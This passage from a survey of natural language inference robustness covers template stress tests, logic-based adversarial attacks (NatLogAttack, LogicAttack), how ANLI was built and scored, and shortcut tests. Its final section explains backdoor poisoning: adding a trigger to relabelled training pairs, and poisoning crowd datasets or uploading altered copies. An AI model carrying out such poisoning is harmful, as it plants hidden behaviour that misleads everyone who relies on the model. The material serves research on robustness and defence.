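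| Numbers | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" | 21–31% |

In the negation test, Naik and colleagues found more wrong answers of "neutral" than of "contradiction", even though the word "not" often signals contradiction in MNLI. The extra words "false", "is" and "true" don't occur in the premise, so they lower the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and this seems to have mattered more than the negation. In the antonym test the overlap is nearly complete, and about 86% of the errors were answers of "entailment".

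The antonym test has the least reliable labels, because replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction. At least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 86% of a sample, compared with 91% for the number test.

Retraining helped only with the exact phrase used in training. After one simple model was trained on pairs with "and false is not true" added, its accuracy on test pairs containing the same phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored 49.0% when the added statement was "green is not red".

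### Models that look alike on MNLI

Chien and Kalita ran all three sets of tests on the same models. MT-DNN is a version of BERT with additional training on the nine GLUE tasks.

| Accuracy | MNLI | One-word changes | Stress tests, average | HANS, not entailed: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 92.2% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 9.5% | 22.9%* |
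| MT-DNN-base | 84.2% | 92.9% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| BERT-large | 85.8% | 94.2% | 77.2% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 44.7% |
| MT-DNN-large | 86.7% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 88.1% | 31.2% | 22.9% |

*Chien and Kalita's summary gives 4.88%, but their results for the five templates average 22.9%.

The four BERT-based models are within 2.5 points of one another on MNLI and almost as close on the one-word changes, but on HANS they differ by up to 33 points in a single column. BERT-large was right on 90% of pairs with verbs like "said that", and BERT-base on 30%. Every model did badly on some templates. None got more than 3% right when the premise was two statements joined by "or", such as "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author," and the hypothesis was the first of them.

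Part of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs. McCoy and colleagues' BERT scored 16% on the overlap pairs and Chien and Kalita's BERT-base scored 55%, although both are the same size and reach 84% on MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an average of 9.5% over three training runs of BERT, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another. The variation does confirm that MNLI accuracy poorly predicts HANS accuracy, since even copies of the same model can differ widely on HANS.

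### Editing a pair by natural logic

HANS can only test sentences that fit its templates. *NatLogAttack*, by Zi'ou Zheng and Xiaodan Zhu, edits existing pairs using natural logic, a system for working out how changing a word affects what a sentence entails.

The system has seven relations between two expressions, and the attack uses five. "Mommy" and "mother" are equivalent. "Bird" entails "animal", and "animal" has the reverse relation to "bird". "Human" and "nonhuman" are negations, because everything is exactly one of the two. "Bird" and "dog" are alternatives, because nothing is both but many things are neither.

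How a swap affects the whole sentence depends on the word's position. In an upward position, replacing a word with a broader one produces a sentence that follows from the original. For example, if two dogs are outdoors, then two animals are outdoors. In a downward position, replacing a word with a narrower one does this, so if all the kids run, then all the boys run. Words such as "no", "not" and "all" create downward positions.

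The attack combines these facts with a rule for each label change. The examples below use the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label before and after | Required relation | Old hypothesis | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | Old entails new | There are animals outdoors | There are organisms outdoors |
| Contradiction, contradiction | New entails old | The pets are sitting on a couch | The pets are sitting on a leather couch |
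| Neutral, neutral | New entails old | Some puppies are running to catch a stick | Some puppies are running to catch a small stick |
| Entailment, contradiction | Old and new can't both be true | There are animals outdoors | There are no animals outdoors |
| Entailment, neutral | New entails old, but old doesn't entail new | There are animals outdoors | There are brown animals outdoors |
| Contradiction, entailment | The denial of old entails new | The pets are sitting on a couch | It is not true that the pets are sitting on a couch |

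Suppose the hypothesis is "No animals are outdoors", which contradicts the premise, and the attacker wants to keep that label:

1. The table requires a new hypothesis that entails the old one, so the new sentence has to make a stronger claim.
2. "Animals" comes after "no", which is a downward position. There, a broader word makes the claim stronger.
3. WordNet lists "organism" as a broader term for "animal", which gives "No organisms are outdoors."
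4. If that were true, no animals would be outdoors either. But the premise puts two dogs in a field, so the new hypothesis is false, and any answer except "contradiction" is a mistake.

The swap in the other direction, to "No cats are outdoors", would make the pair neutral.

NatLogAttack generates many such edits, including inserted and deleted phrases, and keeps the ones a language model rates as most fluent, up to 100. It submits them one at a time. If none works, it edits the most promising one again, up to 500 attempts per pair.

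Four of the six rules guarantee the new label as long as the relations between the words are right. The two that aim for "neutral" do not, because they are based only on how the new hypothesis relates to the old one, not on the premise. For example, changing "There are animals outdoors" to "There are dogs outdoors" should produce a neutral hypothesis, since the first sentence does not entail the second. But the premise mentions dogs, so the correct label is still entailment. The neutral hypothesis "The animals are young" could also become "The animals are kittens", which contradicts the premise.

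Zheng and Zhu therefore had at least three crowd workers label each edited pair. They counted an attack as a success only if most of the workers chose the intended label and the edited pair fooled the model.

| Human-validated success on BERT, label kept (average queries per success) | SNLI | MNLI matched | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% (43) | 39.7% (50) | 56.9% (43) |
| TextFooler | 34.5% (58) | 37.3% (75) | 47.3% (51) |
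| BERT-Attack | 31.6% (76) | 37.4% (87) | 39.9% (62) |

On MED, a dataset about upward and downward positions, NatLogAttack beat TextFooler by almost 10 points. On SNLI and MNLI, it beat the better of the two other attacks by only one or two points, so logic made the attack more efficient there but not much more successful. TextFooler's 37.3% on MNLI is far above the previous section's estimate of one pair in seven, but here only a simple majority of workers had to agree, and TextFooler could also change the premise.

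Attacks that changed the correct label needed far fewer queries, averaging between 1 and 5 for SNLI and MNLI. The human-validated success rate against RoBERTa was 56.8% on SNLI for changes from entailment to neutral. For changes from entailment to contradiction, the rate against BERT was 37.9%. Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable to attacks that change the correct label.

Judging by the query counts, some of the successes may have another explanation. In the attack on BERT from entailment to contradiction, a success took an average of 1.0 queries. If the first edit had often failed, later edits should have succeeded on some pairs and raised the average. It is more probable that the first edit nearly always left BERT's answer unchanged and that the workers then rejected more than half of the new labels. In those cases, BERT may have been right to keep its answer.

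In one published example, the premise is "Many aliens drank some coke," and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Many aliens drank some soda" to "Many aliens drank some alcohol." The intended label is contradiction, because "soda" and "alcohol" are mutually exclusive terms. But an alien can drink both, so both sentences can be true and "neutral" is at least as good a label.

### Arguments built from whole sentences

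Natural logic can't produce arguments that combine several statements. Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues (2023), in *LogicAttack*, did this with propositional logic, which deals with how "if", "and", "or" and "not" connect whole sentences. They started from entailment pairs such as "The dog runs towards the ball" (p) and "A dog runs" (h). One rule, modus tollens, states that if p implies h and h is false, p is false. It gives this new pair:

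- Premise: "If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs. No dog runs."
- Hypothesis: "The dog does not run towards the ball."

They used six rules, two of them in both directions, and also tried negating the hypothesis. In the table, q and k are the premise and hypothesis of a second entailment pair.

| Attack | New premise | New hypothesis | Success on RoBERTa, SNLI | Success on GPT-4, SNLI | Success on GPT-4, MNLI |
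|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus tollens | If p then h; not h | Not p | 99.7% | 50.6% | 72.3% |
| Constructive dilemma | If p then h; if q then k; p or q | h or k | 34.7% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive dilemma | If p then h; if q then k; not h or not k | Not p or not q | 93.6% | 18.8% | 63.2% |
| Bidirectional dilemma | If p then h; if q then k; p or not k | h or not q | 73.4% | 11.7% | 30.6% |
| Transposition | If p then h | If not h then not p | 99.7% | 22.7% | 47.1% |
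| Transposition, reversed | If not h then not p | If p then h | 95.4% | 16.2% | 42.9% |
| Material implication | If p then h | Not p or h | 98.6% | 11.1% | 40.7% |
| Material implication, reversed | Not p or h | If p then h | 85.6% | 29.8% | 69.9% |
| Negated hypothesis | p | Not h | 1.1% | 9.7% | 5.6% |

The correct answer is "contradiction" for the last attack and "entailment" for all the others. The average success rate across the seven models that Nakamura and colleagues tested was about 50% on SNLI and 56% on MNLI. Attacks with more negations, such as the destructive dilemma with four, tended to succeed more often than those with fewer, such as the constructive dilemma with none. A single negation caused little trouble, since RoBERTa detected almost every negated hypothesis.

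The arguments are easier than they look. Because p already entails h, "If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs" is true in any scene and adds no information. The modus tollens example needs only one step, from "No dog runs" to the claim that a particular dog does not run towards a ball. In the transposition and material implication attacks, the hypothesis is logically true whatever the premise. RoBERTa, which fails on almost all of these examples, is therefore failing to find a short inference inside long and unusual sentences.

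Some of the labels are also doubtful. GPT-3 wrote the negations, and a check of 500 found about 98% of them correct, so roughly 8% of the pairs with four negations may contain an error. The material implication attacks use "either ... or", which many readers take to mean that exactly one option is true. On that reading, "Either the dog does not run towards the ball or a dog runs" is false if this dog lies still while another runs. The instructions for GPT-4 and the other prompted models also defined entailment loosely, as two sentences that "agree with each other" rather than one that follows from the other.

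Nakamura and colleagues then made about 9,000 attacked pairs from 1,000 SNLI training pairs and added them to RoBERTa's training data. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 56.1% to 0.7%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at about 91.6%. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as better logical reasoning, but the test can't establish that. Eight of the nine kinds of training pair are labelled "entailment" and contain "if ... then" or "either ... or", so a model could resist all eight attacks by answering "entailment" whenever it saw this wording. Adding invalid arguments in the same style would check for this, such as "If the dog runs towards the ball, then a dog runs. A dog runs," with the hypothesis that the dog runs towards the ball. HANS includes this kind of control, because only half of its pairs are entailments.

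### Bad reasoning or odd wording

One of NatLogAttack's valid edits produced the sentence "The purple alien did not throw tennis balls on her cellphone." People rarely write like this, so a model may fail on such a sentence because of the unusual wording and still reason well about ordinary text.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, while workers in an earlier study scored 92% on MNLI, so people find the HANS sentences hard too. A fairly small number of extra training pairs also removed most of the errors on HANS and LogicAttack, which would be surprising if the models couldn't do the reasoning. Chien and Kalita describe this kind of retraining as a way to tell whether the training data or the model is at fault. If a model passes the test after seeing a few examples and does as well as before on ordinary pairs, the gap was in the original training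 data. If it still fails, the problem is probably the model.

The pattern of errors on HANS is harder to explain by odd wording alone. The models got nearly all of the entailed pairs right and nearly all of the non-entailed pairs wrong, although both use the same vocabulary and the same stiff style. Crowd workers were about equally accurate on both, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%. So the models were relying on overlap, at least with these sentences. The HANS results don't rule out that the models use grammar correctly in more familiar sentences and rely on overlap only when the wording is strange.

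Glockner and colleagues' test avoids the problem because its sentences are ordinary captions with a word changed. ESIM and DAM still failed it, so their weakness was real, while BERT mostly passed. The objection applies most strongly to LogicAttack, where the inferences are simple, the wording is the strangest, and retraining removed almost all of the errors.

The rules also follow formal logic, while NLI labels are supposed to reflect what a typical reader would infer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) treats these as separate standards and measures which one a model follows when they conflict. Some of the logical rules are themselves disputed. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that linguists disagree about whether "only" creates a downward position in the ordinary sense, and that "many" has two readings. An attack that depends on either word has a less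 certain label than one that depends on "no".

### Which failures persist in newer models

Fine-tuned encoder models still fail on HANS. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), BERT scored 52.4% overall and between 1% and 10% on the three groups of non-entailed pairs. Small language models may do no better. Gemma 3 1B, which generates its answers, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

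Larger language models rely on overlap much less. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% on HANS for GPT-4o without any examples in the prompt, and cites an earlier figure of 75% for ChatGPT-3.5. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably score higher. Min and colleagues also found that a higher score on HANS does not necessarily mean better reasoning. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model output "no" more often, which is the correct answer for the difficult pairs in HANS.

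Overlap may still help large models on other material. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that these models tended to be less accurate on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared less wording. They also tended to be less accurate when the sentences were longer, so overlap may not be the cause.

The best models can now judge formal arguments accurately. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether 14 models could tell if a conclusion follows from two general statements. Six scored above 95%, while five scored below 70%, including Llama 3.2 1B at 51.9%.

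The remaining errors come mostly from interpreting sentences. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used a theorem prover to check the individual steps in language models' arguments. The prover rejected only 2.8% of the steps the models labelled modus ponens (if p then h; p; so h). It rejected 11.5% of those that applied a general statement to a particular case and 28.7% of those that restated a claim in other words. Many of the rejected steps relied on knowledge that the premises did not state. A strict prover has to reject such steps, but some would be acceptable under the looser standard of SNLI and MNLI.

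## Pairs written to fool a model, and how newer models score

Rules and templates determine the correct label, but they often produce sentences that few people would write. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid crowd workers to write hypotheses in ordinary English until one fooled a model, and other workers then checked the label. The resulting dataset, ANLI, separates models that score the same on SNLI. RoBERTa-large and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both score 92.6% on SNLI, but they score 28% and 61%, respectively, on ANLI's third round.

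### How people and models built ANLI

Each pair went through four steps:

1. A worker received a short passage as the premise, along with a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The model answered, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If it chose another label, the worker explained why the model had probably failed.
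4. Two other workers labelled each pair that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The researchers discarded pairs that were still in dispute.

One premise in the second round explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". A worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment", but the correct label is contradiction.

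After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new pairs and used it as the target in the next round. In the second and third rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT-large | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies |
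| Its training data | SNLI and MNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and RTE |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test pairs | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Hypotheses that seemed to fool the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Hypotheses that other workers confirmed had fooled it | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
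| Average attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The development and test sets contain only confirmed successes. The training sets also contain hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, which nobody else checked.

### The first scores

Random guessing would score about 33% on each round. Nie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, and also XLNet, which they had not used to build the dataset.

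| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| BERT, all data including ANLI | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa, all data including ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| XLNet, all data including ANLI | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% | 89.6% |

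BERT scores zero on the first test set because that set contains only pairs that this model got wrong. Training on ANLI raised every ANLI score, and the section on defences discusses the drawbacks of such training.

The clues that give away labels in SNLI and MNLI don't help on ANLI. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses from those two datasets, and it scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three rounds. But ANLI's writers left clues of their own. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa that also trained on ANLI scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. On the second and third, that is within three points of the RoBERTa that was given the premises too. Nie and colleagues conclude that the pairs are so difficult that the best models did no better than guessing from the hypothesis. A score of 44% on the third round is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the premise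 at all.

Some of these clues are specific to individual writers. Part of each test set comes from workers who wrote no training pairs, and RoBERTa scored 49.7% on that part, compared with 53.7% on the full test sets. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

### Equal on SNLI, far apart on ANLI

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, compared encoder models with language models available only through an online service. They trained the encoders on all of SNLI, about 550,000 pairs, and fine-tuned the language models on 10,000 of those pairs. They did not train any of the models on ANLI or MNLI. Each language model score is an average over five training runs.

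| Model | SNLI pairs used | SNLI | MNLI matched | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.63% | 85.82% | 42.90% | 29.36% | 28.28% |
| DeBERTa-base | 550,000 | 92.64% | 84.68% | 40.34% | 34.08% | 31.82% |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.13% | 87.75% | 53.15% | 41.53% | 37.13% |
| Command R | 10,000 | 91.14% | 86.99% | 63.58% | 55.78% | 52.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.47% | 86.93% | 65.98% | 58.10% | 55.38% |
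| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.61% | 88.30% | 72.68% | 64.10% | 61.45% |

All six models score within two points of one another on SNLI and within four on MNLI, but the weakest language model beats the best encoder by at least 10 points on each ANLI round. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer a suitable baseline for research on robustness but may still be useful for data that resemble the training set.

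The language models' lead is not this large on every hard test. On WANLI, a dataset modelled on difficult MNLI pairs, DeBERTa-large scored 61.6%, slightly above Command R and GPT-4o-mini and one point below Gemini. The experiment doesn't show whether the language models' advantage comes from how they work or from their size and the amount of text they were trained on. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that this training text may have included some of the test pairs.

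MNLI used to be a hard test for models trained on SNLI, and vice versa. In 2017, ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI after training on MNLI. GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 10,000 MNLI pairs scored 91.4% on SNLI, about one point lower than when it was fine-tuned on SNLI. For newer models, the two datasets are so similar that testing on one after training on the other reveals little.

An earlier version of the paper, *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025), also tested whether training methods designed to remove bias would let DeBERTa-large catch up with the language models. The most successful method, Product of Experts, raised its average on six hard test sets from 48.4% to 54.0%, still below all three language models. The gain came entirely from one set in which every correct answer is entailment, where its score rose from 45.8% to 89.8%. Its average on the other five sets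 fell by about two points, and its score on the first ANLI round fell by more than five. A model can achieve that rise on the all-entailment set by answering "entailment" more often.

### What fine-tuning on SNLI changed

Stacey and colleagues also tested two of the language models before fine-tuning.

| Test set | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
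| SNLI | 85.0% | 92.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| MNLI matched | 84.6% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| ANLI 1 | 77.0% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| ANLI 2 | 63.9% | 58.1% | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| ANLI 3 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
| WANLI | 64.9% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| FEVER, as NLI pairs | 73.5% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| Likelier of two causes or effects | 63.6% | 56.2% | 92.3% | 75.8% |
| Implied entailments | 60.8% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 58.8% |

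Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini raised its SNLI score by more than seven points but lowered its scores on most other tests, including a drop of 11 points on the first ANLI round. The main exception was MNLI, where scores rose for both models, probably because MNLI's writers worked from almost the same instructions as SNLI's.

Gemini lost the most accuracy on implied entailments. In one example, whispers follow Mrs. Lopez down the street as she throws an empty chip bag onto her overgrown lawn. The hypothesis, that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property, is labelled entailment. SNLI's writers often produced neutral sentences by adding a plausible motive or cause, so a model trained on their work may learn to label such inferences neutral. But GPT-4o-mini did not lose accuracy on this test, so this explanation can't be complete.

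The comparison makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. Before fine-tuning, each model was given three examples with step-by-step reasoning and reasoned before it answered. The fine-tuned models learned to output the label directly. Some of the drop in ANLI scores may therefore come from skipping the reasoning rather than from what the models learned from SNLI.

Other evidence suggests that this effect is large. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) prompted GPT-4o with eight labelled examples, without fine-tuning it. When the examples included explanations, which led GPT-4o to write one before answering, its accuracy on the first ANLI round rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. It reached 77.4% when GPT-4o had to explain how each of the three labels could be right before choosing one. Neither change helped on SNLI, where accuracy stayed between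 90% and 91%. Reasoning thus improved accuracy on ANLI but not on SNLI, the same pattern that Stacey and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning.

A comparison without this flaw shows a much smaller effect. When Stacey and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set from 5,000 to 20,000 SNLI pairs, GPT-4o-mini's score on SNLI rose from 92.2% to 92.8%. Its average on the hard test sets was almost unchanged, going from 59.7% to 59.6%, and its average on the easier ones fell from 81.0% to 79.2%.

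They then tried to limit the damage by replacing 15% of the 10,000 training pairs. Using replacements that the model was most uncertain about raised the average on the hard sets by 1.5 points but hardly changed the ANLI scores. Using pairs that the model got wrong did not help, and when the researchers read 50 of those pairs, they judged 54% to be mislabelled, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. ANLI scores improved most when the replacements were new pairs that the language model wrote, with four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on more than one of those sentences. Gemini's scores on the three ANLI rounds rose to 76.3%, 66.7% and 64.2%, recovering between a third and a half of the points lost through fine-tuning.

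### Scores in 2026

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested newer models on MNLI and ANLI, but not SNLI, for *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). They gave the language models instructions but no training on the task, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in all of them except Grok 4.7, which can't run without it. They also removed every noun from both sentences of each pair to see how well each model still performed.

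| Model | MNLI matched | ANLI, average | Kept without nouns, MNLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned* | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |
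| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |

*A base-size model for MNLI, and a large one that had also trained on ANLI for ANLI.

MNLI accuracy has become a poor guide to which model is better. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, scores 17 points higher than Grok 4.7 on MNLI but more than 26 points lower on ANLI. Grok's scores come from only the first 400 pairs of each test, but sampling error can't explain differences that large.

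A low MNLI score may not reflect poor reasoning, because the labels depend on how the writers separated "definitely" from "might be", and a model that has never trained on their examples has had no chance to learn this. Fine-tuning on SNLI raised Gemini's MNLI score by five points while its ANLI scores fell, which fits this explanation. Some models also favour one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of ordinary MNLI pairs, although each label is correct for about a third of them.

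These results probably understate what the best models can do. Only one of the language models could reason before answering, and it had the highest ANLI score. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only one OpenAI model, GPT-4o from 2024, and none from Anthropic or Google. The prompt also affects scores. GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three ANLI rounds in their test, but 64.4% in Honda and Oka's test with eight plain examples.

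ANLI is still hard for smaller open models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six on the third round and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Without examples, the three smallest models scored between 45 and 47, while Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 30B scored between 60 and 62. Adding examples to the prompt raised the scores by 2 to 7 points, but those gains are from the best of many prompts tried on the same test, so the gain from a prompt chosen in advance would be smaller.

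Zhang and Sheng (2026) write in *Token-Context Attention for NLI* that even models with just under a billion parameters perform at chance on ANLI. That can't be true of all such models, because RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, averaged 56% in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test after training on ANLI.

### Answering without the nouns

Without its nouns, the contradiction about the two dogs becomes "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a." A person could hardly label it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives this treatment:

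share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (ordinary accuracy − chance)

Removing the nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 87.8% to about 72.5%. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. On ANLI its accuracy fell from 56.1% to about 39%. Every model that answered directly kept a larger share on MNLI than on ANLI, by 13 to 54 points. For most of the language models, the researchers first corrected for any general preference for one label, because removing the nouns made that preference much stronger.

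One possible reason is that language models have seen MNLI before and recognise the damaged pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text used for an earlier OLMo model. It contained the premises of about 70% of the pairs in ANLI's first two rounds, where the premises come from Wikipedia, but of only 21% of MNLI pairs. It contained only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset. With their nouns removed, pairs whose premises were in the collection were no easier to answer than other pairs.

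They then built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid known clues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs meant to avoid clues. When the researchers left only the nouns and verbs, removing function words such as "not", the pattern reversed.

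This is good evidence that newer models can use MNLI's shortcuts even without training on the task, but weaker evidence that they depend on those shortcuts. When the nouns are missing, a "not" in the hypothesis may be the best clue left, so "contradiction" is a sensible guess. By rewriting premises, Srikanth and Rudinger showed that a model able to guess from the hypothesis may still use the premise when it is informative.

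Evidence about other languages is much thinner. In *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on pairs with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another, built from sentence templates and automatic translation. Most of the models scored close to chance even when both sentences were in English, and Gemma-7B scored 17%, far below chance. Because these models did so poorly in English, their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by switching languages. Abdaljalil and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic and caution that its effects may come from the translations or from how they extracted the answers.

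### Whether ANLI is hard for the right reasons

ANLI's test sets contain only pairs that fooled BERT or RoBERTa, so part of their difficulty may be specific to those two models. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) describes this as a general risk of building a test around a model. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, fooled most models when it came out, but BERT soon solved it.

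Nie and colleagues' results show clear signs of this bias. When both models were trained on all the data, BERT scored 16 points lower than RoBERTa on the first round, which workers wrote to fool BERT. On the second and third rounds, which workers wrote to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored less than one point lower, even though it was five points behind on MNLI. XLNet scored higher than RoBERTa on the second and third rounds but lower on the first.

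RoBERTa-large is therefore the wrong model to compare with Gemini. Its 28% on the third round is below chance because the test selected for its mistakes. DeBERTa-large is a fairer choice, since ANLI wasn't written to fool it, but it still trails Gemini by 20 to 24 points. It may share some of RoBERTa's weaknesses because the two have similar designs. Selection against RoBERTa probably doesn't explain most of its gap with Gemini, however, because the gap is 30 points even on the first round, where the target was BERT, compared with 33 to 35 points on the other two.

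Apart from how its pairs were selected, ANLI also differs from SNLI in that its premises are passages of several sentences and its hypotheses often depend on a single detail, such as a date, a number or a comparison. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* found that reducing each text to a graph of simple statements, which tends to lose such details, lowered scores by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 on ANLI. In Nie and colleagues' sample of development pairs, 38% of those from the first round and 32% of those from the second required reasoning about numbers or quantities.

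DeBERTa-large trails Gemini by only three points on FEVER, whose evidence also comes from Wikipedia, so unfamiliar encyclopaedic text alone does not seem to explain the encoders' difficulty.

Disputed labels are harder to assess, because selecting pairs that a model appears to get wrong also selects pairs that the writers mislabelled. Suppose that workers write 1,000 pairs and mislabel 50, and that the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time, whatever the label. It will be wrong on 95 of the 950 good pairs. It will also answer 45 of the mislabelled pairs correctly but be marked wrong. About a third of the 140 apparent errors would be errors in the labels, although only 5% of the labels were bad.

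The check by other workers was meant to remove these pairs, and it removed many. Workers confirmed 62% of the apparent successes in the first round and 49% in the second and third. Some doubtful labels remained. For the pair about melee weapons, one of the three checkers chose "neutral". In a pair from the third round, an auditor-general reveals that someone had removed details from a report, and the hypothesis is "there were discrepancies that the hired person discovered". The label is entailment, which is correct only if the auditor-general counts as "the hired person" and the missing details count as discrepancies.

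A linguist who reviewed 500 development pairs from each round marked 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Readers who label pairs without seeing the official answer might well disagree with it more often, as they do on SNLI and MNLI. Even if the true share were three times as high, doubtful labels would account for only about a third of Gemini's errors on the third round and could not explain its 24-point lead over DeBERTa-large on the same pairs.

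## Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can change the training data can create new weaknesses in a model, whereas evasion attacks exploit existing ones. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, put a quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples. A model trained on this data lost almost no accuracy on ordinary pairs. But when every hypothesis in a difficult test set began with a quotation mark, the model predicted entailment for every pair.

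### What a backdoor does

The quotation mark is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. Let f be the trained model, p a premise, h a hypothesis and y the correct label. T(h) is the hypothesis after the attacker adds the trigger, and y* is the label the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

- Without the trigger, the model is right: f(p, h) = y.
- With the trigger, it gives the attacker's label, whatever the correct one is: f(p, T(h)) = y*.

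In practice, the first condition only means that the model is about as accurate as one trained on clean data.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker usually picks some training pairs that share a label, adds the trigger to each hypothesis and changes the label to y*. The victim then trains a model on these pairs along with the clean ones, and the model learns to associate the trigger with y*.

An ordinary accuracy test can't detect this, because it checks only the first condition. If three of 10,000 test pairs contain the trigger, the backdoor can lower the score by at most 0.03 percentage points. Du and colleagues' poisoned model scored 81.96% on MNLI's development set, compared with 82.37% for the same design trained on clean data, and nobody would find that gap suspicious. Omar (2023) makes the same point about backdoors in general in the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP*. Poisoning that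 lowers a model's overall accuracy is much easier to notice.

An attacker could poison a crowd-written dataset such as SNLI by joining as a worker. The attacker could write a true sentence containing the trigger where the form asked for a false one, and other workers would probably never check it. An attacker could also upload an altered copy of the finished dataset to a site where researchers download data.

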